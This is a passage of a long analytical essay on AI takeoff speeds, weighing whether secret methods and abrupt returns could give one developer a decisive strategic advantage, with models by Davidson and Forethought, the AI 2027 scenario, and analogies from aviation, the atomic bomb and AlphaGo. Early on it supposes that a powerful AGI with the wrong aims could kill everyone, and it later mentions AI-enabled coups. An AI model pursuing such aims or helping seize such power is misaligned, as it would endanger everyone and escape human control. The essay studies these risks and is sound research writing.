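Step 4 requires that somebody can use the weaker system. Yudkowsky thought that governments and bureaucracies would prevent much of this use. He said a car that drives itself well in 99 per cent of situations was worth almost nothing economically. It could earn a great deal in a new city built around it with no other cars on the road, but nobody can get permission to build one. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is of little use when approval takes many months. He expected AI to have little economic value until it was clever enough to get around the rules, and by then it would be dangerous.

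Christiano answered that AI could help make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some countries might refuse, but he thought it unlikely that all would. He said that housing and health care would grow slowly at first on anyone's view. He expected companies to apply AI mostly to making better AI, and guessed that computer hardware and software would be 10 to 20 per cent of the economy by the time AI took over the work of improving itself. Cotra added that chip design, manufacturing and logistics face little regulation and rarely involve the public. Yudkowsky conceded that if the whole cycle of making chips could use much more AI, with nothing else holding it up, that would play a bigger part in a fast takeoff than he usually imagined.

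Christiano conceded to Yudkowsky that a fast takeoff was very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. In that case, everyone may know the path and its payoff, and the technology may improve smoothly. Takeoff would be fast only because nobody was free to act earlier. The third and fourth parts of the premise therefore matter to the argument even if there are no secrets.

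Yudkowsky also doubted that an owner would want to use the weaker AGI. He thought a system that could quickly transform the world despite official resistance would be powerful enough to kill everyone if its makers had failed to give it the right aims. He expected sensible owners to hold it back until they could stop others from building a worse one. This objection would still apply if investors had perfect information.

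### Secrets without jumps, and jumps without secrets

Whether anybody has a secret and whether returns are abrupt are separate questions, which gives four possible worlds.

| | Smooth returns | Abrupt returns |
|---|---|---|
| No secrets | Many developers build and sell weaker systems before the strongest. Leads stay small. This is Christiano's main expectation. | Many developers head for a threshold they all know about. Whoever crosses it first may win by a few weeks. |
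| Secrets | One developer improves steadily by a method that others lack. Its products show rivals that something works, but perhaps not how. | An obscure group crosses a threshold that others did not know was there, and goes from irrelevance to dominance. |

Yudkowsky explicitly considered the second world, in which the path to AGI is crowded and made up of many small innovations, and still expected "weird, discontinuous, and fatal behaviors". Ten laboratories could all know what a reactor needs to reach a multiplication factor of 1 and compete fiercely to get there, but the first to succeed would still go quickly from a faint glow to a chain reaction. Competition affects how soon someone crosses the threshold and how far behind the others are, but it can't create a profitable intermediate stage if the technology doesn't have one.

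For Christiano, however, the two questions are connected. In the second debate he accepted that the disagreement was roughly "innovation" against "industry". He also thinks the easy gains in crowded fields have already been found, which implies that investment itself makes progress smoother.

This is a good reason to expect smoothness wherever progress is the sum of many small improvements. It is a weaker reason where there is a real threshold, since a thousand researchers can approach one just as ten can. Smooth progress also makes a technology hard to keep secret, because weaker versions earn money and attract attention, as the small trial did in the lone believer example. If progress is abrupt, rivals see no sign of it until it is too late. Evidence that AI has improved smoothly is therefore also some evidence against secrets, although it doesn't exclude them.

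Christiano argued against a fast takeoff but still gave it about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### What three months are worth

The faster progress is, the more a given lead is worth. If a leader is L months ahead and capability doubles every T months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). For a lead of three months, counted as twelve weeks where the doubling time is in weeks, this gives:

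| Capability doubles every | Doublings in a three-month lead | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | ¼ | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | ½ | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 6 weeks | 2 | 4 times |
| 3 weeks | 4 | 16 times |

These numbers depend on having a measure of "capability", and Yudkowsky doubted that there was a good one. Christiano suggested using the computing power that a given task requires, which falls as methods improve. The table also doesn't show how large an advantage would be decisive. Four times the capability might be enough to win a war, or only enough to win a larger share of the market.

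The effect is stronger if progress keeps accelerating. If Christiano's sequence continues, with doublings that take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, each half as long as the one before, they all fit into a year. At the start of that year, a three-month lag amounts to half a doubling. When the leader reaches the end of the year, a follower three months behind has had nine months and completed two doublings, while the leader has completed as many as physical limits permit.

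All this assumes that the lead stays at three months, which depends largely on secrecy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first overlooked this and then corrected himself. In 2019 he argued that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He imagined a takeoff like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that during and after the industrial revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others could have conquered the world. In the faster takeoff, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should therefore be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

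*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) withdraws a key part of its author's earlier argument about decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 100 ideas its rivals lack is a year ahead if the rivals find 100 new ideas a year. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rivals find 1,000 a year, and the same 100 ideas put the project only about five weeks ahead. It would need to hoard 1,000 ideas to stay a year ahead.

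Kokotajlo's model has several projects, each progressing in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. A project can publish its discoveries or hoard them. If all projects hoard everything, the leader's advantage in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway: the gap in metres widens, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If the leader instead gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The gap in metres grows slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

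A three-month lead therefore does not automatically become more valuable as progress speeds up. It does if developers keep their methods to themselves, because the lead stays at three months while each month becomes worth more. If most progress is public, the lead shrinks and the advantage stays about the same. Kokotajlo began without the no-secrets premise, and when he allowed for shared discoveries, he found a strong force working against any single winner.

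He gave up only part of the conclusion. He still thought that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also thought that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research does. Spies had decades to steal the methods of the industrial revolution, and a whole economy to steal them from, but during takeoff they might have a few months and one well-guarded company. Christiano had objected that a project which hoards its discoveries can't trade them for what it needs from others, and so falls behind projects that do trade. That is less of a problem for a company that can sell the use of a system without revealing how it works, as search engine companies do. Christiano agreed that a major nation could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a corporation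 could.

### Models with a single frontier

Later models of takeoff are more quantitative, with less discussion of who knows what. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The main quantity in his model is effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. If better methods let developers train the same system with half the chips, effective compute doubles. He estimated how much more effective compute full automation would need than 20 per cent automation, and how quickly money, chips, better methods and AI's own research would supply the difference.

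*Davidson on takeoff speeds* summarizes Davidson's estimate as a takeoff of about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10 per cent chance to a takeoff of under three months, 25 per cent to under a year and 80 per cent to under ten years. One reason for the shorter times is that he expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy.

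Davidson's model assumes the premise. It has one frontier for the whole world, and better algorithms raise it for everyone. Investment also rises as AI becomes more useful, which implies that investors know roughly what they are buying. His result shows that a takeoff can be quick without secrets, given enough feedback from AI to AI research. Allowing secrets would change who finishes first more than the average speed. For instance, if the field's effective compute grew tenfold each year, a laboratory with a private method that multiplied its effective compute by ten would be a year ahead, which is a third of a three-year takeoff. A laboratory whose method multiplied it by 1,000 would be three years ahead, and could finish as the others were starting.

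Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford where Davidson later worked, has studied what happens if software improves quickly while the number of chips stays fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson give the main condition for that progress to accelerate. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the quality of the software is equivalent to doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips. Let r be the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software comes sooner than the last, because the extra researchers more than make up for the problems getting harder. If r is below 1, progress slows down. In the simplest version, each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before, which is 11 per cent less time if r is 1.2 and 35 per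 cent more if r is 0.7.

This condition does not depend on secrets, so software progress could accelerate even if everyone shared every method, and a company's brilliant method would not guarantee acceleration. Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated that such an explosion had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. In this kind of feedback loop, the leader's own AI makes most of the discoveries on the leader's own chips, and the loop can continue without anyone publishing or selling anything. This is close to Kokotajlo's case of cars without wind, in which leads stay the same length but become more valuable. If developers shared their software instead, the acceleration would be much the same, but the leader would gain far less from it. Forethought has treated that gain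 as a danger in itself, and its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups warned about a few people having exclusive access to the strongest systems.

### A known path with guarded methods

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo published with Scott Alexander and others in 2025, keeps only part of the premise. In the scenario, several companies and the Chinese government all know that the way to superintelligence is to automate AI research, and all spend as much as they can on it, but they keep their methods secret. The leading company, called OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, and China catches up partly by stealing one of OpenBrain's models.

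These leads are ordinary early in the scenario and enormous near the end. By September 2027, OpenBrain's AI has made algorithmic progress about fifty times faster, so a one-month lead is worth about four years of progress at the old rate. Without the secrecy, the race would be nearly as fast, but OpenBrain's lead would shrink as rivals copied each advance, and its managers would have less reason to fear losing everything if they paused. In early 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. If that slower pace applied throughout, a three-month lead would be worth what a two-month lead is worth in the scenario.

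Some of the same people have since proposed removing the secrets deliberately. Kokotajlo and many co-authors wrote "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence. As Frazier describes it on a Lawfare podcast, the United States and China would become extremely transparent about their AI research, so that neither has to race for fear of the other. Under this plan, governments would have to remove the secrets, whereas Christiano expected competition to remove many of them.

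### A path that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues about AGI, drops the premise altogether. In *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement* (2025), he argued that large language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the human brain, eventually will. He expects little time to pass between experts broadly knowing how AGI works and superintelligence arriving. The gap could be two years, or both could come out of a single training run.

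He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research will make it superintelligent. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By contrast, he reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years of work for the same progress, nearly all of it done by AI. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system with human-level ability. If so, tens of thousands of people and organisations could build one as soon as they knew how.

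Byrnes considered the obvious objection that someone would already have found such a powerful method. He admitted that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier. But he named a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, and he thought the brain was proof that an undiscovered method exists. He also pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had remained unproved despite a $1 million prize. A proof made with AI settled the conjecture in November 2026, but the example still shows that a valuable problem can stay open for a very long time. Byrnes also expected language models to help researchers search for the new kind of AI, but only as tools, like search engines and programming tools.

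The most detailed criticism came from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in a comment on the essay. He essentially applied Christiano's argument to a method nobody has found yet. He argued that an early version would be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain. Somebody would run it on a huge cluster, probably in combination with language models, and use it to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, so the parts of the brain's method must have been useful separately. Byrnes answered that early versions might exist but do nothing language models couldn't already do, so they would attract little attention until they were almost finished.

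That answer combines a secret with abrupt returns. If large companies were already funding brain-like AI in proportion to its real prospects, Byrnes's takeoff would be just as fast, since so little work remains after the first impressive result, but several groups would probably get there together. Without the premise, the winner is an obscure group and the world is unprepared. In his view, it would be worse if the method became common knowledge at the last moment, because thousands of people could then use it. He thought the only way to slow down deliberately would be for one group to be far ahead, keep its algorithms extremely secret and use its lead for testing. Even then, he expected it to gain months at best.

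## What the history of technology shows

Byrnes conceded that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps, and Christiano's argument against a fast takeoff relies on the same pattern. Researchers have tried to measure this pattern by counting sudden jumps in performance and by counting inventions that several people made independently.

### Sudden jumps in performance

Both sides of the 2021 debate referred to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a small research group that last revised it substantially in 2020. The group began with about ninety suggestions of possible jumps in progress, many of them answers to questions it had posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). It ended up with data on 38 trends, including bridge length, explosive power and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

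The group measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but arrived in five, so the jump is 95 years. The group called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if, in its judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it.

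The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 of the large ones were also robust. Ten events produced all 14. On average, large robust jumps supplied about 14 per cent of the progress in a trend. The group was looking for jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are elsewhere.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported that trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. This fits Christiano's view, because he expects smooth progress mainly in what many people are trying hard to improve, and a single feature is often not what customers care about most.

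Few of the ten events depended on a secret. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. But it apparently never filled its holds, and it lost money for years, so rivals missed nothing by not building it. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air in the First World War, when the previous record was about 1 mile. The shells were small and inaccurate, and Grace suggests that such a gun had long been feasible but not worth building.

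The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, brought a sudden jump in crossing speed, even though several crews had been preparing to compete for a large newspaper prize. The winners crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, because aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before any had the range to make the trip. Anyone following both speed and range could have predicted the jump.

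The transatlantic telegraph is closer to the case of a lone believer backing a method that others think is a poor bet. Telegraphs already worked on land. Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a cable across the ocean, put in a lot of his own money and kept raising more after others had lost interest. A cable worked for about a month in 1858, but there wasn't another working one until 1866. Grace attributes most of the delay to lack of support.

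Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are a better example of a secret. Physicists thought their best theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, until a ceramic unexpectedly superconducted at roughly that temperature in 1986. A related material passed 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. The whole field had missed something valuable, but once the first result was out, many people could look for more.

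Smooth trends don't rule out secrets either. For years the most advanced computer chips have depended on extreme-ultraviolet printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, yet chips did not improve faster than their trend when the machines arrived. If one company holds the method behind every record and improves it by 20 per cent a year, a graph of the records looks the same as it would if ten companies shared the method.

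### Several inventors at once

Independent invention is more direct evidence of who knew what. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made separately at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five men who each claimed to have invented the steamboat. The sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples by 1961, and noted that people had been independently noticing the pattern since the early nineteenth century.

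Lists like these show that multiple discovery happens but not how often, because nobody counted the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to estimate the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, a rival would finish first on about 2.5 per cent of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publishing, more than one team had worked on 2.9 per cent of proteins. Disputes at the American patent office over who invented something first suggest a rate of only 0.02 per cent.

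If other people together have a 2 or 3 per cent chance of making a discovery in any year, the chance that none of them makes it in 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. At that rate, if the discoverers gave up, no one else would make most discoveries within 20 years. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities, and the American Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague helped him with it.

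Important discoveries attract more people. The most popular protein cluster drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is 10 per cent per year, the probability that nobody else makes it in 20 years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concluded that science is most fragile where an idea proves important only in retrospect, since few people will have been looking for it. In such cases, the second part of the no-secrets premise, that the payoff is known, fails.

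Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) covers only major inventions, about 190 of them, from a Wikipedia list spanning 1800 to 1970. Potter searched the history of each for other serious attempts, or for earlier descriptions that could plausibly have worked. He found at least one for 105 inventions, and for 72, or 38 per cent of the list, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries, for example, discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. Potter thinks his results are weak evidence that even ideas whose importance nobody foresaw had several inventors, because his list includes some of those ideas. But he could not separate them from the rest, and he had to rely on some guesswork to decide which efforts were independent.

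These results are evidence against the idea that one genius finds what nobody else could, but they are weaker evidence that the path was common knowledge. Two people who invent something independently don't know each other's methods, so each has a secret until one of them publishes or sells something. A tiny difference in timing can also lead to a long commercial advantage. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray, and Bell's company won the legal dispute three years later. INSEAD Knowledge contrasts this with science, where several teams can share the credit for a discovery.

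In a later essay quoted by (Roughly) Daily, Potter had an AI model estimate when each of 166 inventions first became possible and when it became straightforward. Thirty could plausibly have appeared more than a century earlier, but 29 of those date from before 1900. Of the 60 inventions from 1900 onward, three-quarters appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward. Potter does not vouch for the model's accuracy. If the estimates are roughly right, modern inventors notice opportunities quickly by historical standards. But ten years is a very long time in AI, and Christiano's argument depends on somebody taking a profitable step within months.

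### The Wright brothers

Wilbur and Orville Wright began with what others had published. Their first glider, in 1900, produced only about half the lift they expected, and the second did worse. They built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 wing shapes and found that accepted figures for lift and drag were wrong. Many rival designers wanted an aeroplane that would keep itself steady, but the Wrights built one that the pilot had to balance constantly, in all three directions. Their 1902 glider made hundreds of successful flights.

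The Wright brothers flew with an engine in December 1903, having spent about $1,000. Nine days earlier, a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had crashed into the Potomac River for the second time. Langley had received $50,000 from the War Department. Money and official support had gone to a different design from the one that worked, which is close to what Yudkowsky fears might happen with AGI.

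The brothers then treated their knowledge as a secret. They stopped flying between October 1905 and May 1908 and wouldn't show the machine to buyers who had not signed a contract. They faced Arrow's problem, since a customer who had examined the aeroplane closely might no longer have needed to buy it. They had flown a full circle in September 1904, and nobody in Europe officially flew a circle of at least a kilometre until January 1908, so by that measure they led by more than three years. The lead did not last long once they flew in public. Wilbur amazed French aviators in August 1908, and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel less than a year later.

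After the main debate, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues discussed whether the Wright brothers really had a Thielian secret. Bensinger suggested, on Christiano's behalf, that plenty of people could see that flight was possible and that there were things to discover about it, but they also saw, correctly, that it wouldn't make them rich. On this account, the Wrights simply cared more about flying than most people did. Christiano agreed that the Wrights "knew a bit of stuff", but he had said earlier, in a discussion with colleagues, that a Wright Flyer needed to become much better before it mattered, and he thought this was closely connected with why so few people were working on flight.

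There is good evidence for his reading. The Flyer had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909, and its first flights covered only hundreds of feet. The American army turned the Wright brothers away in 1905. According to an estimate from Potter's AI model, the aeroplane had to wait for a light enough engine rather than a new theory of aerodynamics. If so, the opportunity had not been open for long.

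The two readings are compatible. The Wrights knew things that their rivals didn't, and they had few rivals partly because the immediate reward was small. The question for AI is whether a first version can be both obscure and powerful. In another discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Cotra explained that on Christiano's view AI has already had its first flight. She compared the Flyer to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that set off the boom in deep learning. The years of investment since then correspond to the decades in which aeroplanes slowly became useful.

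Yudkowsky objected that people in 1903 could not have predicted the Wright brothers' flight by looking for profitable predecessors, because earlier machines didn't fly. He expects AGI to arrive in the same way, except that the first machine would be powerful from the start. Their example supports his view that such an event is hard to foresee, but not his view that it would have large effects immediately.

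### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is a closer match for a sudden and powerful invention. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if an atom absorbed one neutron and emitted two, a chain reaction could release enormous energy, but he did not know which element would do this. He patented the idea, and in 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine".

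Most of the secrecy around Szilard's idea ended in early 1939, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin published evidence that uranium atoms could split. Physicists in several countries quickly saw the implication. Szilard asked colleagues not to publish measurements of the neutrons released, but in April a group in Paris published its results anyway. From then on, anyone who followed the physics journals knew that a chain reaction might be possible, though many doubted it would lead to a usable bomb.

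Some important details stayed secret. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235. The true figure was tens of kilograms, but their estimate made a bomb seem practical. That year Szilard and Enrico Fermi also withheld their finding that pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. A German measurement had made graphite look unsuitable, and Germany's project depended on scarce heavy water instead.

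In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they must be working on a bomb, and wrote to warn Stalin. The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all had wartime programmes, and Britain merged most of its work into the American one in 1943. Only the United States spent enough to produce a weapon during the war. Grace puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at around $23 billion in 2018 prices.

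The American nuclear lead over the Soviet Union lasted about four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. Spies helped to shorten it, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. A month before the Soviet test, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and the British knew a great deal of what the Americans knew, but Britain didn't test its own bomb until October 1952, seven years after the Americans. Much of the American lead therefore came from factories, materials and money rather than secrets.

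The atomic bomb is mixed evidence for the no-secrets premise. Experts in several countries knew the general path, and governments could see that success would be valuable. But few had the resources to pursue it in wartime, and those that tried lacked some of the methods. As a result, the United States held a monopoly for years, though it did not use it to disarm its rivals.

The gain in explosive power was also abrupt. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace suggests that one reason for the jump is that people understood nuclear weapons were possible only after they were already worth pursuing on a huge scale. There was no earlier period when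 a small investor could have profited from a small chain-reaction bomb.

However, the study found no clear improvement in destruction per dollar from nuclear weapons. Christiano made a similar point (Christiano and colleagues). He thought the bomb would have delivered significantly more destruction per dollar only after a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars more. He also thought it was no accident that the country that built the bomb accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's munitions spending. He saw the bomb as the outer limit of what was plausible for AI, a case in which somebody could spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky suspected that, with enough hindsight, one could draw a graph on which even nuclear weapons looked like part of a normal trend.

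### Whether bridges are evidence about AI

Bensinger, who had pointed out that an undiscovered fact can surprise even an efficient field, doubted that we can learn much about AGI from any of this history. He compared a universe in which an undiscovered algorithm can do science as well as a human without much computing power with one in which no such algorithm exists. He saw no reason why bridges and steamships should have developed differently in the two.

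Bensinger imagined an alien telling somebody in 1800 that new physics would one day make city-destroying bombs possible. That person could not have known whether the first bomb would take a large industrial project. If the physics had been different, one person might have built it quietly, the way Andrew Wiles spent seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Bensinger thought even very uncertain reasoning about the physics would be more useful than a long list of other inventions.

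Shah, the DeepMind researcher who had defended the use of regularities without known causes, gave a numerical example. If only one of 20 past technologies had a sudden large effect, someone who knows nothing special about the next technology should give it about a 5 per cent chance of having one. He agreed that "totally new physics" would be a reason to raise that estimate. But he saw no equivalent for AI, because he didn't think the human brain was clearly a different kind of thing from existing neural networks.

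He compared this to the claim that a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton hidden in her house. Most people don't, so one can reasonably put the chance below 10 per cent without knowing anything about Alice. If she turns out to run a haunted house every Halloween, the estimate should go up a lot. Bensinger thought people already had this kind of information about AGI, because human intelligence has taken over the world once. He said that someone standing in a bookshop doesn't worry that most shops don't sell books.

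Shah made up the figure of one in 20 to explain his reasoning, but the AI Impacts data allow a rough check. Each trend averaged 0.001 large robust jumps per year, or about a 1 per cent chance per decade. Such jumps made up 14 per cent of total progress. Because AI progress is very fast, the estimate based on years is probably too low for AI, but both figures are also too high because the sample favours trends with jumps. A starting estimate of 5 per cent is reasonable on this evidence, but so is one several times higher or lower.

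Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI takeoff, put the case against a secret method more strongly. He already expected progress to accelerate wildly as AI began to improve AI. He said that also expecting a secret algorithm with no cruder predecessors to appear at that moment would add a "separate, additional miracle" (Christiano and colleagues). He thought that individual breakthroughs largely average out when thousands or millions of people contribute ideas, and that this had been true of computer science too.

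Shulman's objection is strong if the acceleration and the secret are independent, because two unlikely events are much less likely to happen together than either is alone. It is weaker if the secret method starts the acceleration, as in Byrnes's account of brain-like AI, because only one event then has to happen, although it may still be unlikely.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that the history of technologies such as bridges may be evidence of how people make discoveries, even if it isn't evidence of how intelligence works. If great leaps of insight are rare, and AGI can be reached with or without one, people will probably take the route that doesn't need one. Bensinger answered that this still wouldn't show how powerful the result would be. But the route also matters for the no-secrets premise, and Ngo's argument is a reason to expect that the first route to AGI will be one many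 people can follow.

### Where a crowded field ends

Christiano expects big jumps from small groups only in fields where few people work. This is hard to test, because almost any field can look crowded or empty depending on how it is defined. In 1903 a fair number of people worked on flight, including balloons and airships, but few were building powered aeroplanes. If a small group used a new method to build AGI tomorrow, a defender of Christiano could say that few people had been working on that method, even though many worked on AI. Unless the field is defined in advance, Christiano's claim doesn't predict anything.

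A defender can avoid this by defining the field in advance according to what customers want, rather than how the product works. New technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace. If the market is large, investors will tend to notice the newcomer and put money into it before it overtakes the older technology. On this definition, the Wright Flyer was a poor newcomer to passenger transport, and ocean liner companies had 16 years' warning before an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic non-stop.

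This definition makes Christiano's view of AI falsifiable. If an obscure method suddenly outperformed the best AI systems at work that already earned billions of dollars, that would count against his view, however few people had been using the method. But even with a definition fixed in advance, people who watch only the final result may get no warning. Someone who followed only the records for crossing the Atlantic, for example, would have seen no sign before 1919 that aeroplanes were coming.

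### Steve Jobs's missing successor

Yudkowsky also used the difficulty of replacing exceptional people as evidence about projects. By his account, Steve Jobs could offer a successor almost unlimited money but could not find anyone with even 90 per cent of his taste in user interfaces. A successful founder had told Yudkowsky he would pay $100 million for someone who could do 80 per cent of the founder's own work. Yudkowsky had spent years writing essays in the hope of training people to do his own work, reasoning that there must be many people much like him, but he thought this had largely failed.

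He concluded that few people come close to the most outstanding ones, because reaching that level means passing several thresholds before skills start to build on each other. There are eight billion humans with nearly the same brain design, while AI projects are far fewer and differ more. If there are such large gaps even between the best humans, he argued, the leading AI project may have no close rival either.

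The story about Jobs is weak evidence. When Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was recalling what an acquaintance had told him. Ngo also thought Apple's share price looked very healthy under Tim Cook, Jobs's successor. A reader of the exchange pointed out that another Jobs might well exist but be hard to identify, since nobody can fully test a candidate without handing over the company. Christiano saw little connection between the story and his expectation that future technologies would behave like past ones. He saw no conflict between gradual technical progress and large differences between people.

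Shulman accepted that people like Jobs are rare, but thought ordinary statistics could explain why. Someone close to the top in several abilities is much rarer than someone close to the top in one. If one person in 1,000 has each of three unrelated qualities, only one in a billion has all three, or about eight people alive today. Large markets then turn modest differences in ability into enormous differences in income.

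He preferred to estimate the gaps between projects directly, from data on market shares and on how long innovators stay ahead. Based on this data, he expected the leader in a new technology to be "months to a few years" ahead, and a few firms, often with one clearly dominant, to hold most of the market. He did not expect the leader to be able to relax for years unless something like a network of users protected it. Even a lead of months could be decisive if progress became fast enough, so this estimate doesn't settle the dispute about takeoff.

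### Thiel's own investments

Karnofsky believed that none of Thiel's physical-technology companies had come close to achieving its grand vision, though some had made money by doing something far less exciting. He thought this record might be significant evidence on whether secrets exist. The only reason he could find to take Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden jump more seriously than those startups' promises was that general intelligence is "different".

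A good investor can be wrong about most of the secrets he bets on. Suppose he puts $10 million into each of 20 companies that claim to have one. If 19 fail completely and the last returns $1 billion, he gets back five times what he invested. His profit shows that at least one opportunity was underpriced, but anyone judging the next such claim by his record should still give it about a 5 per cent chance of being right.

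SpaceX is an awkward case for Karnofsky. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested in it in 2008, and by 2021 SpaceX was regularly reusing its boosters and had carried astronauts into orbit. It had not settled Mars, so whether it had come close to its vision depends on which part of the vision counts. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015, and no other company did so until Blue Origin in November 2025. That lead of almost ten years is well outside Shulman's range. SpaceX kept it even though everyone knew the method worked and Blue Origin had belonged throughout to Jeff Bezos, one of the richest people in the world.

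## Past AI advances: who foresaw them and who could copy them

AI developers have usually caught up with each other much faster than SpaceX's rivals did, even after advances that astonished experts. Four such advances are well documented: DeepMind's Go programs, its protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, the scaling of language models, and models that reason at length before answering. One can test the no-secrets premise on them by asking whether the method was public, who believed in it, how much rivals had spent, and how long they took to match the result.

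### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Many people had thought such a win was at least ten years away. David Fotland, who had written a Go program, told Scientific American after the first match that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

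Some people had expected superhuman Go play sooner. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), the policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend of past Go programs and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was off by only a year. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, predicted it would take five years at most. Game-AI experts at a gathering around the same time generally agreed that Google or another large organisation could speed up progress with a serious effort. People in the field knew about the opportunity, but hardly anyone was funding the work.

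The main ingredients were public too. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and Facebook's researchers were already doing the same. But Facebook had one or two people on the project, compared with DeepMind's 15 to 20. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), reportedly far more than any earlier Go program. With 48 ordinary processors and one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best older programs.

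In a September 2021 discussion with colleagues, Christiano tried to estimate how far ahead of trend AlphaGo was. He started with stones, which Go players use to measure differences in strength. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. He estimated that DeepMind's best later version was 7 to 10 stones above that trend, about 3 of them because of extra computing power, and roughly five years ahead of the nearest competition. Yudkowsky worried that somebody might have picked stones in hindsight because they made progress look predictable. He thought the obvious measure was Elo, the rating system used in chess.

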